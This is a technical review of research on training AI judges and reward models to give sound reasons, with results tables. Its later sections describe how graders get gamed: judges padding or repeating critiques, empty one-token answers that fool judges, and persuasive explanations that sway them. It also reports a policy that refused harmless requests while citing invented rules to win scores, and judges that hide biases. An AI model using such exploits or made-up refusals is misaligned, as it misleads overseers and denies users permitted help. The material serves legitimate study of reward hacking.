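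In R-Align, the judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and the meta-judge passes its reasons, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged comments from several human annotators into one explanation. The other datasets had only labels, so Gemini was instructed to justify the given label, citing tone, brevity or formatting if it found no larger difference. If annotators chose a response because of a shortcut, the reference may therefore present that shortcut as a good reason. Gemini was too expensive to use throughout training, so the open model gpt-oss-120b served as the meta-judge.

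The three rewards differ in how they score a right verdict that isn't based on the annotators' reasons. Suppose a judge writes eight assessments of the same pair. Two reach the right verdict for the annotators' reasons, four reach it for other reasons, and two reach the wrong verdict. The table shows how strongly GRPO would push each assessment's probability up (+) or down (−), with λ = 1 for the bonus. In the last column, the two well-reasoned assessments receive equal rewards and the other six receive none.

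| Assessment | Verdict only | Bonus for similarity | Multiplied, or both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, annotators' reasons | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Right verdict, other reasons | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Outcome-only training makes the lucky assessments more likely, the bonus leaves their likelihood roughly unchanged, and the stricter rewards make them less likely. The drawback of the stricter rewards is that a right verdict with poor reasons earns the same as a wrong verdict. Lai and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, so these exact numbers do not apply to R-Align, but its rewards have the same order.

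Grading the reasons did not reduce the accuracy of the verdicts. Wang and his co-authors report that a 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9 per cent on two benchmarks when its reasons were graded and 76.8 when only its verdicts were. With 30 billion parameters, the averages were 84.6 and 80.3. R-Align's gains were smaller, between 0 and 4 points at 14 billion parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports averages of 64.8 with the bonus and 61.6 without it, but the seven scores behind the 64.8 actually average 63.4, so the gain is about two points.

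### Policies trained against these judges

All three studies then trained policies against a judge graded on both its reasons and its verdict, and against an outcome-only judge that was otherwise trained in the same way. The table shows the results in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals where the study gives them.

| Reward used to train the judge | Test of the policy | Outcome-only judge | Judge with graded reasons |
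|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied (30-billion-parameter judge) | Creative writing | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) |
| Multiplied (30 billion) | Hard prompts | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) |
| Both must pass (14 billion) | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Both must pass (8 billion) | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Bonus for similarity (7 billion) | Wins when the two policies compete | 39.4 | 52.3 |

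Every comparison favours graded reasons, though the intervals for hard prompts overlap. The clearest gain in Wang and his co-authors' study is in creative writing. They attribute it to requirements that such prompts often contain, such as a word limit or a required story element, which a careless judge overlooks. But on these prompts, the rationale consistency of the judge trained with graded reasons barely rose during training, from 0.24 to 0.25, while the outcome-only judge's fell to 0.17. The seven-point gain may therefore reflect harm from outcome-only training as much as any improvement from graded reasons.

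Lai and colleagues help to separate these possibilities because they also trained policies against the original Qwen3 models, which had no judge training. Those policies averaged 58.1 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 59.1 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Outcome-only training of the judges lowered the first average by half a point and raised the second by about a quarter of a point, so it contributed almost nothing. Grading the reasons as well raised the averages by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

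The benefit was uneven across the eight benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, grading the reasons lowered the policy's score by more than three points on tests of following precise instructions and of long conversations. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the only drop was 0.7 points, in programming.

Five of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check: two sets of competition mathematics, expert science questions, programming and following precise instructions. These are the closest this study comes to measuring true quality. On these five, training with graded reasons scored higher than outcome-only training by an average of 1.7 points with the smaller judge and 1.2 with the larger. But all four trained policies scored below the starting policy's average of 57.8. The best of them, trained with the larger judge and graded reasons, averaged 57.0. Graded reasons therefore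 reduced the damage from training on checkable tasks. The gains over the starting policy came from the benchmarks of open-ended conversation.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, four language models compared the two policies' responses, and all four preferred the policy trained with graded reasons. The margin ranged from 23 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 6 for Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5. That policy also wrote shorter responses, so padding does not explain the preference.

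The same study also tests exploitation more directly. The two judges selected the best of N programs written by a 7-billion-parameter policy, and automatic tests checked whether the selected programs worked.

| Selection | Outcome-only judge | Judge with graded reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Best of 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Best of 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Best of 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

A longer search gave worse programs with the outcome-only judge, as in overoptimization, but better ones with the judge whose reasons were also graded. The outcome-only judge's decline amounts to only three or four of the benchmark's 164 problems and could be chance. The gap of 18 problems between the judges at N = 8 is much harder to explain by chance. On mathematics problems, results improved with N for both judges, reaching 66.0 and 67.6 per cent. Best-of-8 selection applies very mild optimization pressure,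 at 1.2 nats.

The policies were also trained only briefly, for 90 steps in one study, 100 in another and roughly 150 in the R-Align experiments. The reasoning judges in the previous section looked best after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policy trained with them was already fooling the gold evaluator. Most of the largest gains from graded reasons were also measured by a language model, which a policy could be fooling in a similar way.

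R-Align's policy training also automatically failed any response that exceeded the length of a reference answer by more than a set limit, between 40 and 60 per cent. This rule applied whichever judge was used, so the experiment doesn't test whether graded reasons remove a length bias.

None of the three studies plots the judge's score against an independent measure of quality over a whole training run, both for judges trained with graded reasons and for judges trained on outcomes alone. Without these curves, a better final policy could mean that the judge was harder to exploit or that it was more accurate from the start. The studies also did not run the control with mismatched reasons. Where a stronger model wrote or merged the reference reasons, part of the benefit may come from imitating that model.

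### A judge whose policy collapsed

The R-Align study began with the observation that two existing judges had nearly identical accuracy but differed in spurious correctness. One was RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with rewards for correct verdicts. The other was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without further training.

| Test set | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3 |
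|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judge's reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average benchmark score kept improving only with Qwen3 as the judge. With RRM-32B, the score collapsed. The RRM-32B run shows clear overoptimization, which the judge's accuracy did not predict.

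Lai and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to exploit the superficial cues mentioned in RRM-32B's reasons. The comparison can't establish this because the judges also differ in size, training data and origin. The policy was a Qwen3 model, while RRM-32B was built on a different model, and that mismatch alone can harm training.

To test the idea more broadly, Lai and colleagues took seven judges and correlated each one's fidelity score and accuracy with the average benchmark score of the policies trained with it. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for accuracy. With only seven judges, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from about −0.5 to 0.9 for accuracy.

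The claim that accuracy predicts policy quality poorly also depends largely on RRM-32B. For the other six judges (the two Qwen3 models and the four judges trained from them), the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity still predicts policy quality slightly better.

### Grading reasons without a reference

Sun and his co-authors object to the standard that all three studies use. A reason can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on a false claim. They therefore grade three properties of the reason itself:

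- **Soundness.** Language models split the critique into separate claims and check whether the cited evidence supports each one and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A claim scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage.** Another model lists the important differences between the responses without seeing the critique or its verdict. The critique gets credit for each difference that it addresses with a sound claim.
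- **Decision support.** The grader asks whether the sound claims would still favour the verdict if everything the critique left unsaid counted against it.

Decision support directly penalizes verdicts that rest on minor points. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3, and each is compared on a scale from −1 (B is far better) to +1 (A is far better). If a critique chooses A and establishes an advantage of at least 0.5 in correctness, but doesn't mention style, its worst case is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its score is 0.53. If it instead establishes the same advantage in style and doesn't mention correctness, its worst case is −0.55 and its score is 0.23. The score is low even if the remark about style is true, because that remark isn't enough to justify the verdict.

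The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score for one property can't make up for a very low score for another. The judge then learns from pairs of critiques to prefer the better one. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both critiques reach the same correct verdict, so only the quality of their reasons distinguishes them.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained this way averaged 64.1 on two benchmarks, compared with 60.9 for an outcome-only judge trained on the same data. For a Llama model of the same size, the averages were 54.8 and 51.2. R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 60.7 on these benchmarks, no better than the outcome-only Qwen3 judge, though its training data were different. Higher accuracy on fixed test sets is only weak evidence that a judge would resist a search for its errors. The method also still needs a model to decide which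 differences matter, so training may not remove a shortcut that this model shares with the judge.

A claim about a mathematical proof is easier to check than a claim about style. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to list the flaws in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs, and the judge's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. As expected from the guessing argument, the judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing flaws to justify it.

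The team therefore asked experts to rate the judge's written analyses, and trained a meta-judge on those ratings. The meta-judge checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's new reward was the product of three parts:

format × closeness of the score × quality of the analysis

The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. The meta-judge that supplied the training reward also measured this improvement, so the figures may overstate it.

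The judge then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and that assessment went through the same kind of check. The policy's reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the self-assessment's grade. A policy that submits a worthless proof therefore gets up to 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately and nothing if it declares the proof perfect.

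As the policy improved, its new proofs became training data for the judge. The judge wrote several analyses of each proof, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-judge's assessments confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Unlike the judges in the other studies, this judge was repeatedly trained on the outputs being optimized against it.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and refined the best-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. They accepted complete solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A heavy search for high scores had therefore produced correct proofs, and the experts' grades are stronger evidence of that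 than another model's opinion. However, Shao and colleagues did not train a policy against a judge without the meta-judge, so we can't tell how much of this reliability came from grading the reasons and how much from retraining the judge on new proofs.

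## Can the reasons themselves be gamed?

Rewarding a judge for good reasons creates another score that can be gamed. The judge may learn to write whatever reasons its grader rewards. A policy may learn to write responses that lead a reasoning judge to the wrong verdict. And if a judge's stated reasons have little effect on its verdict, improving them would not make the verdict harder to exploit.

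### Judges that exploit the reward for their reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* at first rewarded the judge for recall, the share of the annotator's points that also appear in the judge's critique. Recall had been the most accurate measure tested on the paper's 49 hand-labelled critiques, agreeing with 46 of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison. In training, however, the judge learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores.

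Recall doesn't penalize remarks that match none of the annotator's points. If an annotator made two points and the judge lists 20 remarks that include both, recall is perfect. The researchers therefore switched to F1, which penalizes unmatched remarks. In this example F1 is 0.18, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. But a judge that makes both points can add three irrelevant remarks and still get the bonus, with an F1 of 0.57.

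Longer training with F1 led to a new failure in which the judge repeated identical critiques and its responses became very long. Its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. Repetition raises precision if the grader counts every copy. One matching argument among four gives a precision of 25 per cent, but five copies of it alongside the same three others give 63 per cent. The researchers then instructed the grading model to check for repeated arguments first, but their account of the problem gives no figures for the effect.

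Wang and colleagues match reasons to human points one-to-one, so repeating a reason gains nothing because the second copy has no human point left to match. A longer list can still score higher. Their reward adds up the precision at each match, so adding a reason at the end of the list can raise the score but will not normally lower it. With four human points, a fourth match in twentieth place still adds 0.05. They fixed the list length for every model in their evaluations, but not in training.

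Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict. Their final method removes this incentive by multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict. In a milder version of the experiment, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* let the judge keep its bonus for good reasons after a wrong verdict. The judge averaged 62.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 63.4 when a wrong verdict cancelled the bonus. That difference is small, but without the cancellation the reward also stagnated or fell late in training.

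That study used a scalar meta-judge where human critiques were missing, and the researchers compared a version trained once, before the judge's own training began, with one they updated at every step. Both were about equally accurate at first, as measured by agreement with Gemini's comparisons to human critiques, but the fixed version became less and less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

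In the version with updates, each training step first retrained the meta-judge on the judge's latest critiques of pairs that people had explained, then used it to score the rest. This meta-judge stayed accurate, and in one experiment the judge trained with it did about as well as a judge graded against human critiques throughout. The whole method made each training step 26 per cent longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17 per cent longer for a 32-billion one, with some of the work running in parallel. The accuracy test used pairs from the same collection as the human critiques, so it doesn't show whether the meta-judge stayed accurate on the other 128,000 comparisons. It also doesn't distinguish deliberate-looking exploits, such as repetition, from a harmless change of style that the fixed meta-judge had never seen.

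### Policies that exploit a reasoning judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the exploit described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model that compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept accepting them.

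The team then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Some were phrases of this kind and others were just a punctuation mark. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct, in per cent. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
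| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 labelled responses | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with 20,000 empty responses added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

For the repair in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled them all as incorrect. None of these sentences appeared in the test. The repaired judge agreed with people about as well as the judge trained without them. Ordinary training on labelled responses had already removed most of the weakness, and the extra examples removed most of the rest. Neither step used explanations. The test was a fixed list of responses that resembled the new training examples, so it doesn't show how the repaired judge would do against a new search for responses that fool it.

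Zhao and colleagues also had two of the judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The larger Qwen model's average rate of false acceptance fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but the smaller one's rose from 12.6 to 40.4. Both became worse on school mathematics, where the smaller one's rate rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. Deleting the question from the judge's input worked much better there, reducing the larger model's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero. Perhaps the judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Reasoning would then make the error more likely. Deleting the question also cut the larger model's rate from 51.4 to 4.9 per cent on one set of general questions, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 on the other. Zhao and colleagues add that a judge often needs to see such questions.

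A policy can also supply reasons for the judge to adopt. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed authoritative references, majority opinions and visible reasoning steps among the things that can sway a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that read images as well as text, and found that attaching a plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points. The effect differed little between plain, step-by-step and persuasive explanations.

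When a plausible explanation was attached, a judge accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the answers it had called definitely incorrect. In a control where the explanation offered no support for the answer, it accepted only 10 per cent, which indicates that the content mattered. The open models lost about 20 points on average, but two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers than before.

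There is also evidence that reasoning makes judges harder to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with their reasoning mode on and off, and concluded that reasoning helps them disregard features such as length and order. Instructions may also help. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested both warnings against particular biases, such as an instruction to examine credentials and citations critically, and a general request to reflect. The general request can be used without knowing the bias in advance. But all these tests use cues that researchers chose, and a policy could find others during training.

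Such a search can find strategies like the one Liu and colleagues observed in a policy that refused harmless requests. After each refusal, the policy cited a rule it had invented for that request and called its own reply appropriate, in effect writing the judge's rationale for it. After preliminary trials, the researchers had already added a rule to the grading instructions against responses designed to win high scores.

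The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a public creative-writing benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. A second judge is therefore a weak safeguard when it accepts the same bad arguments as the first.

In self-rewarding optimization, a model writes several answers to each question, scores them as its own judge, and trains on the resulting preferences. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, attacked this process by changing only the training questions. One attack reordered the questions so that those the model scored least reliably came first. The other added a short prefix that raised the scores without improving the answers. GPT-5 served as the gold evaluator.

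Within three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answer quality on safety questions fell from 88.6 per cent to 39.9 per cent under the reordering and to 32.1 per cent under the prefix. It also fell to 45.4 per cent with no attack, so the method itself caused most of the decline. Larger models declined only when attacked.

Zhu and colleagues separated the harm done by bad scores from that done by a judge that changes along with the policy. They corrupted the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model until 72 per cent agreed with the gold evaluator, then compared ordinary self-rewarding with training against a frozen copy of the judge. After an identical first round, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. When only 17 per cent of scores agreed, it fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

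Their defence weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. It raised the small Llama model's quality under the prefix attack from 32.1 to 66.6 per cent, still far below its starting level. On a Qwen model under the reordering attack, it kept quality at 81.7 per cent, compared with 79.4 for a frozen judge and 86.6 before training.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

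When training rewarded only the reasons, Wang and colleagues' judge argued for one response and chose the other. This case is unusual, but it shows that a judge can produce its reasons and its verdict separately. One way to test an ordinary judge is to change something irrelevant in the input and check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasons mention the change. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge cue-invariant if neither its decision nor its explanation changes when the texts stay the same and only an irrelevant cue differs. Cue-invariance is only a proxy for faithfulness, because a judge could ignore every such cue and still give reasons that played no part in its verdict.

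In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. The table shows how many percentage points the swap moved the judges' choices towards the answer labelled as new, and the percentage of written reasons that mentioned the date. Each test used 100 pairs.

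| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, but never mentioned the date. An honest judge needs to mention a label only when it made a difference, so the share of mentions should be compared with the size of the shift. Gemma and Qwen3 disclosed the label's influence fairly well on factual answers but hardly at all on stories.

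Judges can also mention a label that has little influence on their choices. Qwen3 referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons for factual answers, although swapping those labels hardly changed its choices. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that judges favoured responses labelled as recent or human-written but attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

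All six judges in the 2026 study are old models, and they were instructed to give the verdict before the reason. The reason therefore could not have affected the verdict, as with classifiers that write their label first. The study shows that explanations written after the verdict can hide a bias, but it doesn't test judges that reason first.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For example, a date label might lead a judge to look harder for strengths in the newer answer and then report those strengths accurately. Mentions are also hard to count. In 100 hand-checked cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, the language model used to count acknowledgements found only 31 per cent of the real ones, and 64 per cent of those it reported were false. GPT-4o reported far fewer false ones.

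Editing the reasons is a more direct test. For an input x, a verdict y and a reason r, the experimenter replaces r with an edited version r′ that supports a different verdict, and compares

P(y | x, r) with P(y | x, r′)

The verdict will follow the edit if it depends only on the written reason, whereas the two probabilities will be equal if the judge has in effect decided from x alone. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) ran this kind of test on models that fill in a structured set of intermediate findings before deciding, with edits designed so that the correct decision after each one was known exactly. It concludes that the findings influence the decision but do not reliably determine it.

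This tested structured reasoning in general, not trained reward models, but it is relevant to any judge that writes its critique first, because the verdict can still be based on a shortcut in the response instead of on the critique. None of the rewards for reasons described above would detect this, because they depend only on the text of the critique and the verdict, not on whether changing one changes the other.

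### Reasons written to fit a known label

The reference reasons may have the same defect. When Lai and colleagues had only labels, they showed Gemini 3 Pro the label and asked it to explain the preference. A writer who knows the answer can usually justify it, and might have argued just as fluently for the other response. So the explanation may not describe anything that led the annotator to the label.

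Their own results suggest how often this could happen. On one of the two benchmarks that came without critiques, Gemini agreed with the label only 62.7 per cent of the time when it had to decide for itself. In the remaining 37 per cent of cases, it wrote a reference reason for a preference it did not share. On the other benchmark, it disagreed with the label only 8 per cent of the time. Some of the reasons it wrote in these cases may still be right, since seeing the label can draw attention to a real flaw. But where the label was wrong, training rewards the judge for reproducing a justification of the mistake.

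Human critiques are not immune, because people also explain choices they made on impulse. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which asking annotators for reasons made them evaluate more carefully. This suggests that knowing they will have to explain a choice can at least influence what annotators choose.

### The regress argument

A judge needs checking because it is a learned model with errors that optimization can find. A meta-judge is also a learned model, and training the judge to get high scores from it can find the meta-judge's errors in the same way. A third model added to check the meta-judge would have the same problem.

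Even rare errors matter. Suppose the meta-judge gives full marks to one kind of worthless critique that the judge writes once in 10,000 attempts. A training run that samples eight critiques for each of 164,000 pairs would produce it about 130 times, and reinforcement learning would make it more common each time it was rewarded.

Defenders of graded reasons can reply that a meta-judge with a human reference has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether two texts make the same points, not which response is better. The human text is fixed, so the judge cannot influence it. If matching is easy enough, the regress ends after one step, with a grader that makes few errors for a search to find.

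On ordinary critiques, the evidence supports this. In the 49-critique test, even the small model GPT-4o-mini graded 36 correctly when it had a human critique for comparison, but only 13 without one. In Wang and colleagues' study, the choice of matching model hardly affected the scores. A small Qwen model supplied the reward during training, and DeepSeek-R1 measured the judge's reasons afterward. The reasons still improved, so the judge had not merely learned to exploit the Qwen model.

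Judges can sometimes also check reasons without a reference, at least where logic decides the matter. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step of a correct mathematical solution with a plausible but illogical one, and the judges' accuracy ranged from 81 to 100 per cent depending on the type of change.

The reply holds up less well under optimization. The floods of criticisms and the repeated critiques both exploited a comparison with human references. The judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled also had a reference, a known answer, which is much simpler to check a response against than a critique. Some of them still accepted a blank space or a colon more than 80 per cent of the time. A grader can therefore make serious errors on abnormal inputs even when its task is easy on normal ones.

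A reference can also make a grader overlook whatever the reference omits. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a record to use in checking whether documents were up to date. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most of these faults again when they were warned that the record was incomplete or when it was given less authority, but their false alarms also returned to the old level. The judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two point by point. The study used only 24 pairs, so the details are uncertain. The equivalent error for a meta-judge would be to reject a valid reason that the annotator had not thought of, or to pass a critique that repeats the annotator's points and adds a false one.

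Still, matching against a reference has a practical advantage in that its known failures were easy to recognize, and the researchers could address each with a simple rule: count the unmatched remarks, credit each point only once, and give no credit when the verdict is wrong. No comparable rule stops a policy from persuading a judge that a refusal was appropriate.

The larger limitation is that human references exist only for responses people have already explained, so there is nothing to compare the judge's reasons with when it scores a policy's new responses. A meta-judge trained on human critiques could grade those reasons, but the fixed meta-judge lost accuracy even when only the judge's writing changed, and here the responses would change too. Keeping it accurate would take new human critiques of current responses. Using the system's own verdicts instead is risky, since Zhu and colleagues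 found that errors grew much faster when the judge learned from its own scores. The DeepSeek system for mathematical proofs did replace human labels with its own checks in its last rounds and still produced correct proofs, but errors in a proof are easier to confirm than weaknesses in an essay.

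## Do explanations do better than other ways to harden a judge?

Several judges trained on reasons have outperformed judges trained on labels alone, but their training often differed in other ways. They may have learned from more data per example, copied a stronger model, spent more computation on each verdict or had more careful labels. Any of these could improve a judge regardless of what the reasons contained. Researchers have also hardened judges without using reasons, and one of these judges was tested more strictly than most judges trained on explanations.

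### Other possible sources of the gains

A label that compares two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a written reason can run to hundreds of words. The extra data should help somewhat, but the same money could buy more labels. Suppose an explained label costs one and a half times as much as a bare one. The budget for 10,000 explained labels would then buy 15,000 bare ones, which would cut the excess error by 18 per cent at the slow learning rate. Explanations have to cut it by more than that to justify their cost. Their advantage should be clearest where a shortcut fits every label and more labels would not help.

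In many experiments a stronger model writes the reasons, so the judge may simply absorb that model's knowledge. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning from 100 examples for each type of bias, then trains with GRPO on pairs that contain misleading cues. Any improvement could come from GPT-4o's knowledge, the content of its reasons or the pairs with misleading cues. Training another judge on GPT-4o's verdicts alone could help separate the first two.

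Extra computation is a less likely reason for any gain in robustness. Reasoning judges rewarded only for their verdicts also write at length before deciding, and policies still learned to exploit them. Researchers can rule this reason out by using explanations only in training, so that the finished judge writes nothing before its score.

### Do annotators label better when they have to explain?

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how relevant web pages were to search queries and to give a rationale for each rating. They analysed 10,000 of these judgments. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes the same design in more detail and reports that rationales made the judgments more reliable. Giving a rationale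 added almost no time for workers who had experience with the task. For *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), the group collected about 25,000 more judgments on 5,000 pairs of a document and a search topic.

More reliable labels would help a judge even if training ignored the rationales. Suppose that requiring labelers to explain their labels raises the share of correct labels, p, from 75 to 80 per cent. If the errors are random, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so 100 labels at 80 per cent accuracy are worth 144 at 75 per cent.

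This effect cannot explain the results of the studies that graded a judge's reasons, because those studies trained both judges on the same labels. HelpSteer3's annotators had commented on their choices, so the outcome-only judge also benefited from any extra care they took. Those comparisons isolate the value of training on reasons, but they may understate the value of collecting them. It is uncertain whether the crowdsourcing result carries over, since people agree more easily on the relevance of a web page than on the quality of an essay.

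### Building new training pairs

The simplest way to break a shortcut needs no reasons. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, mixed responses across prompts. They added responses written for other prompts to each prompt and labelled the new pairs by rule:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie, and training moves the predicted preference towards one half.

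In the toy judge that scores a × correctness + b × length, two off-topic answers both have a correctness of zero. If one is a unit longer, their scores differ by b, so they tie only if b = 0. But a neural network can also satisfy the rules by rewarding length only when a response is on topic.

Mixing expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million and raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, although accuracy on its reasoning questions fell by four points. In best-of-64 selection, the ordinary judge's choices beat GPT-4's answers 57.6 per cent of the time, and the choices of the judge trained on mixed pairs beat them 63.0 per cent of the time. After a correction for length, the win rates were 40.5 and 62.8 per cent, so longer answers accounted for much of the ordinary judge's win rate but almost none of the other's. Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut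 by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred responses. The judge trained on mixed pairs was less likely than the ordinary judge to select responses that began with the phrase.

Reasons allow more precise changes to the training data. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two options they preferred and which features decided the choice. They treated every feature a person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers one mushroom for its colour, swapping the two mushrooms' weights should not change the preference, so they added such swapped pairs to the training data with the same label. If only one of six features matters, the other five can be swapped in 31 combinations, so a single answer yields 31 new pairs.

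In the toy example, swapping the lengths changes the score difference from a + b to a − b, so the judge that scores only length gets the new pair wrong. The annotator doesn't have to notice the length shortcut, because the method neutralizes every feature on the researchers' list that the annotator didn't mention. But it misses features that aren't on the list, and it will wrongly neutralize a relevant feature that the annotator forgot to mention.

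In simulations with mushrooms and flight bookings, the combined method needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to learn an accurate reward, especially when few features mattered. Peng and her co-authors also tested it on 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Describing the important features did not take significantly longer than choosing alone, whereas stating a preference on every feature did. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The study measured how quickly a linear model learns and did not test whether a search can exploit that model.

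Text has no separate weight or colour to swap. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite the responses. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they call the oracle, lists the attributes that matter for each prompt, such as accuracy.
2. The oracle makes a good answer worse on one attribute, or a bad answer better. The better version wins the new pair.
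3. The researchers attach an unrelated question to two answers and label them a tie, as in RRM.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary judge gets wrong or is unsure about, and add them to the original data.

One prompt is a request for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The rejected answer lists greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. To make it more accurate, the oracle added that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation, and the judge learns to prefer this version. Training on this pair alone could strengthen a bias toward length, because the edit also made the answer longer. But the judge also learns to prefer another edit that makes the original answer more concise.

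To create a tie, the researchers took two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and replaced the question with one about two standards for serial connections between computers. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the judge should not favor either one for its detail or polish.

The 2026 version of the study reports best-of-N results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the response Crome's judge selected over the one an ordinary judge selected.

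| N | Crome's choice wins | Ordinary judge's choice wins | Tie | Crome's share when there is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 58.1 | 67 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 67 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 66 |
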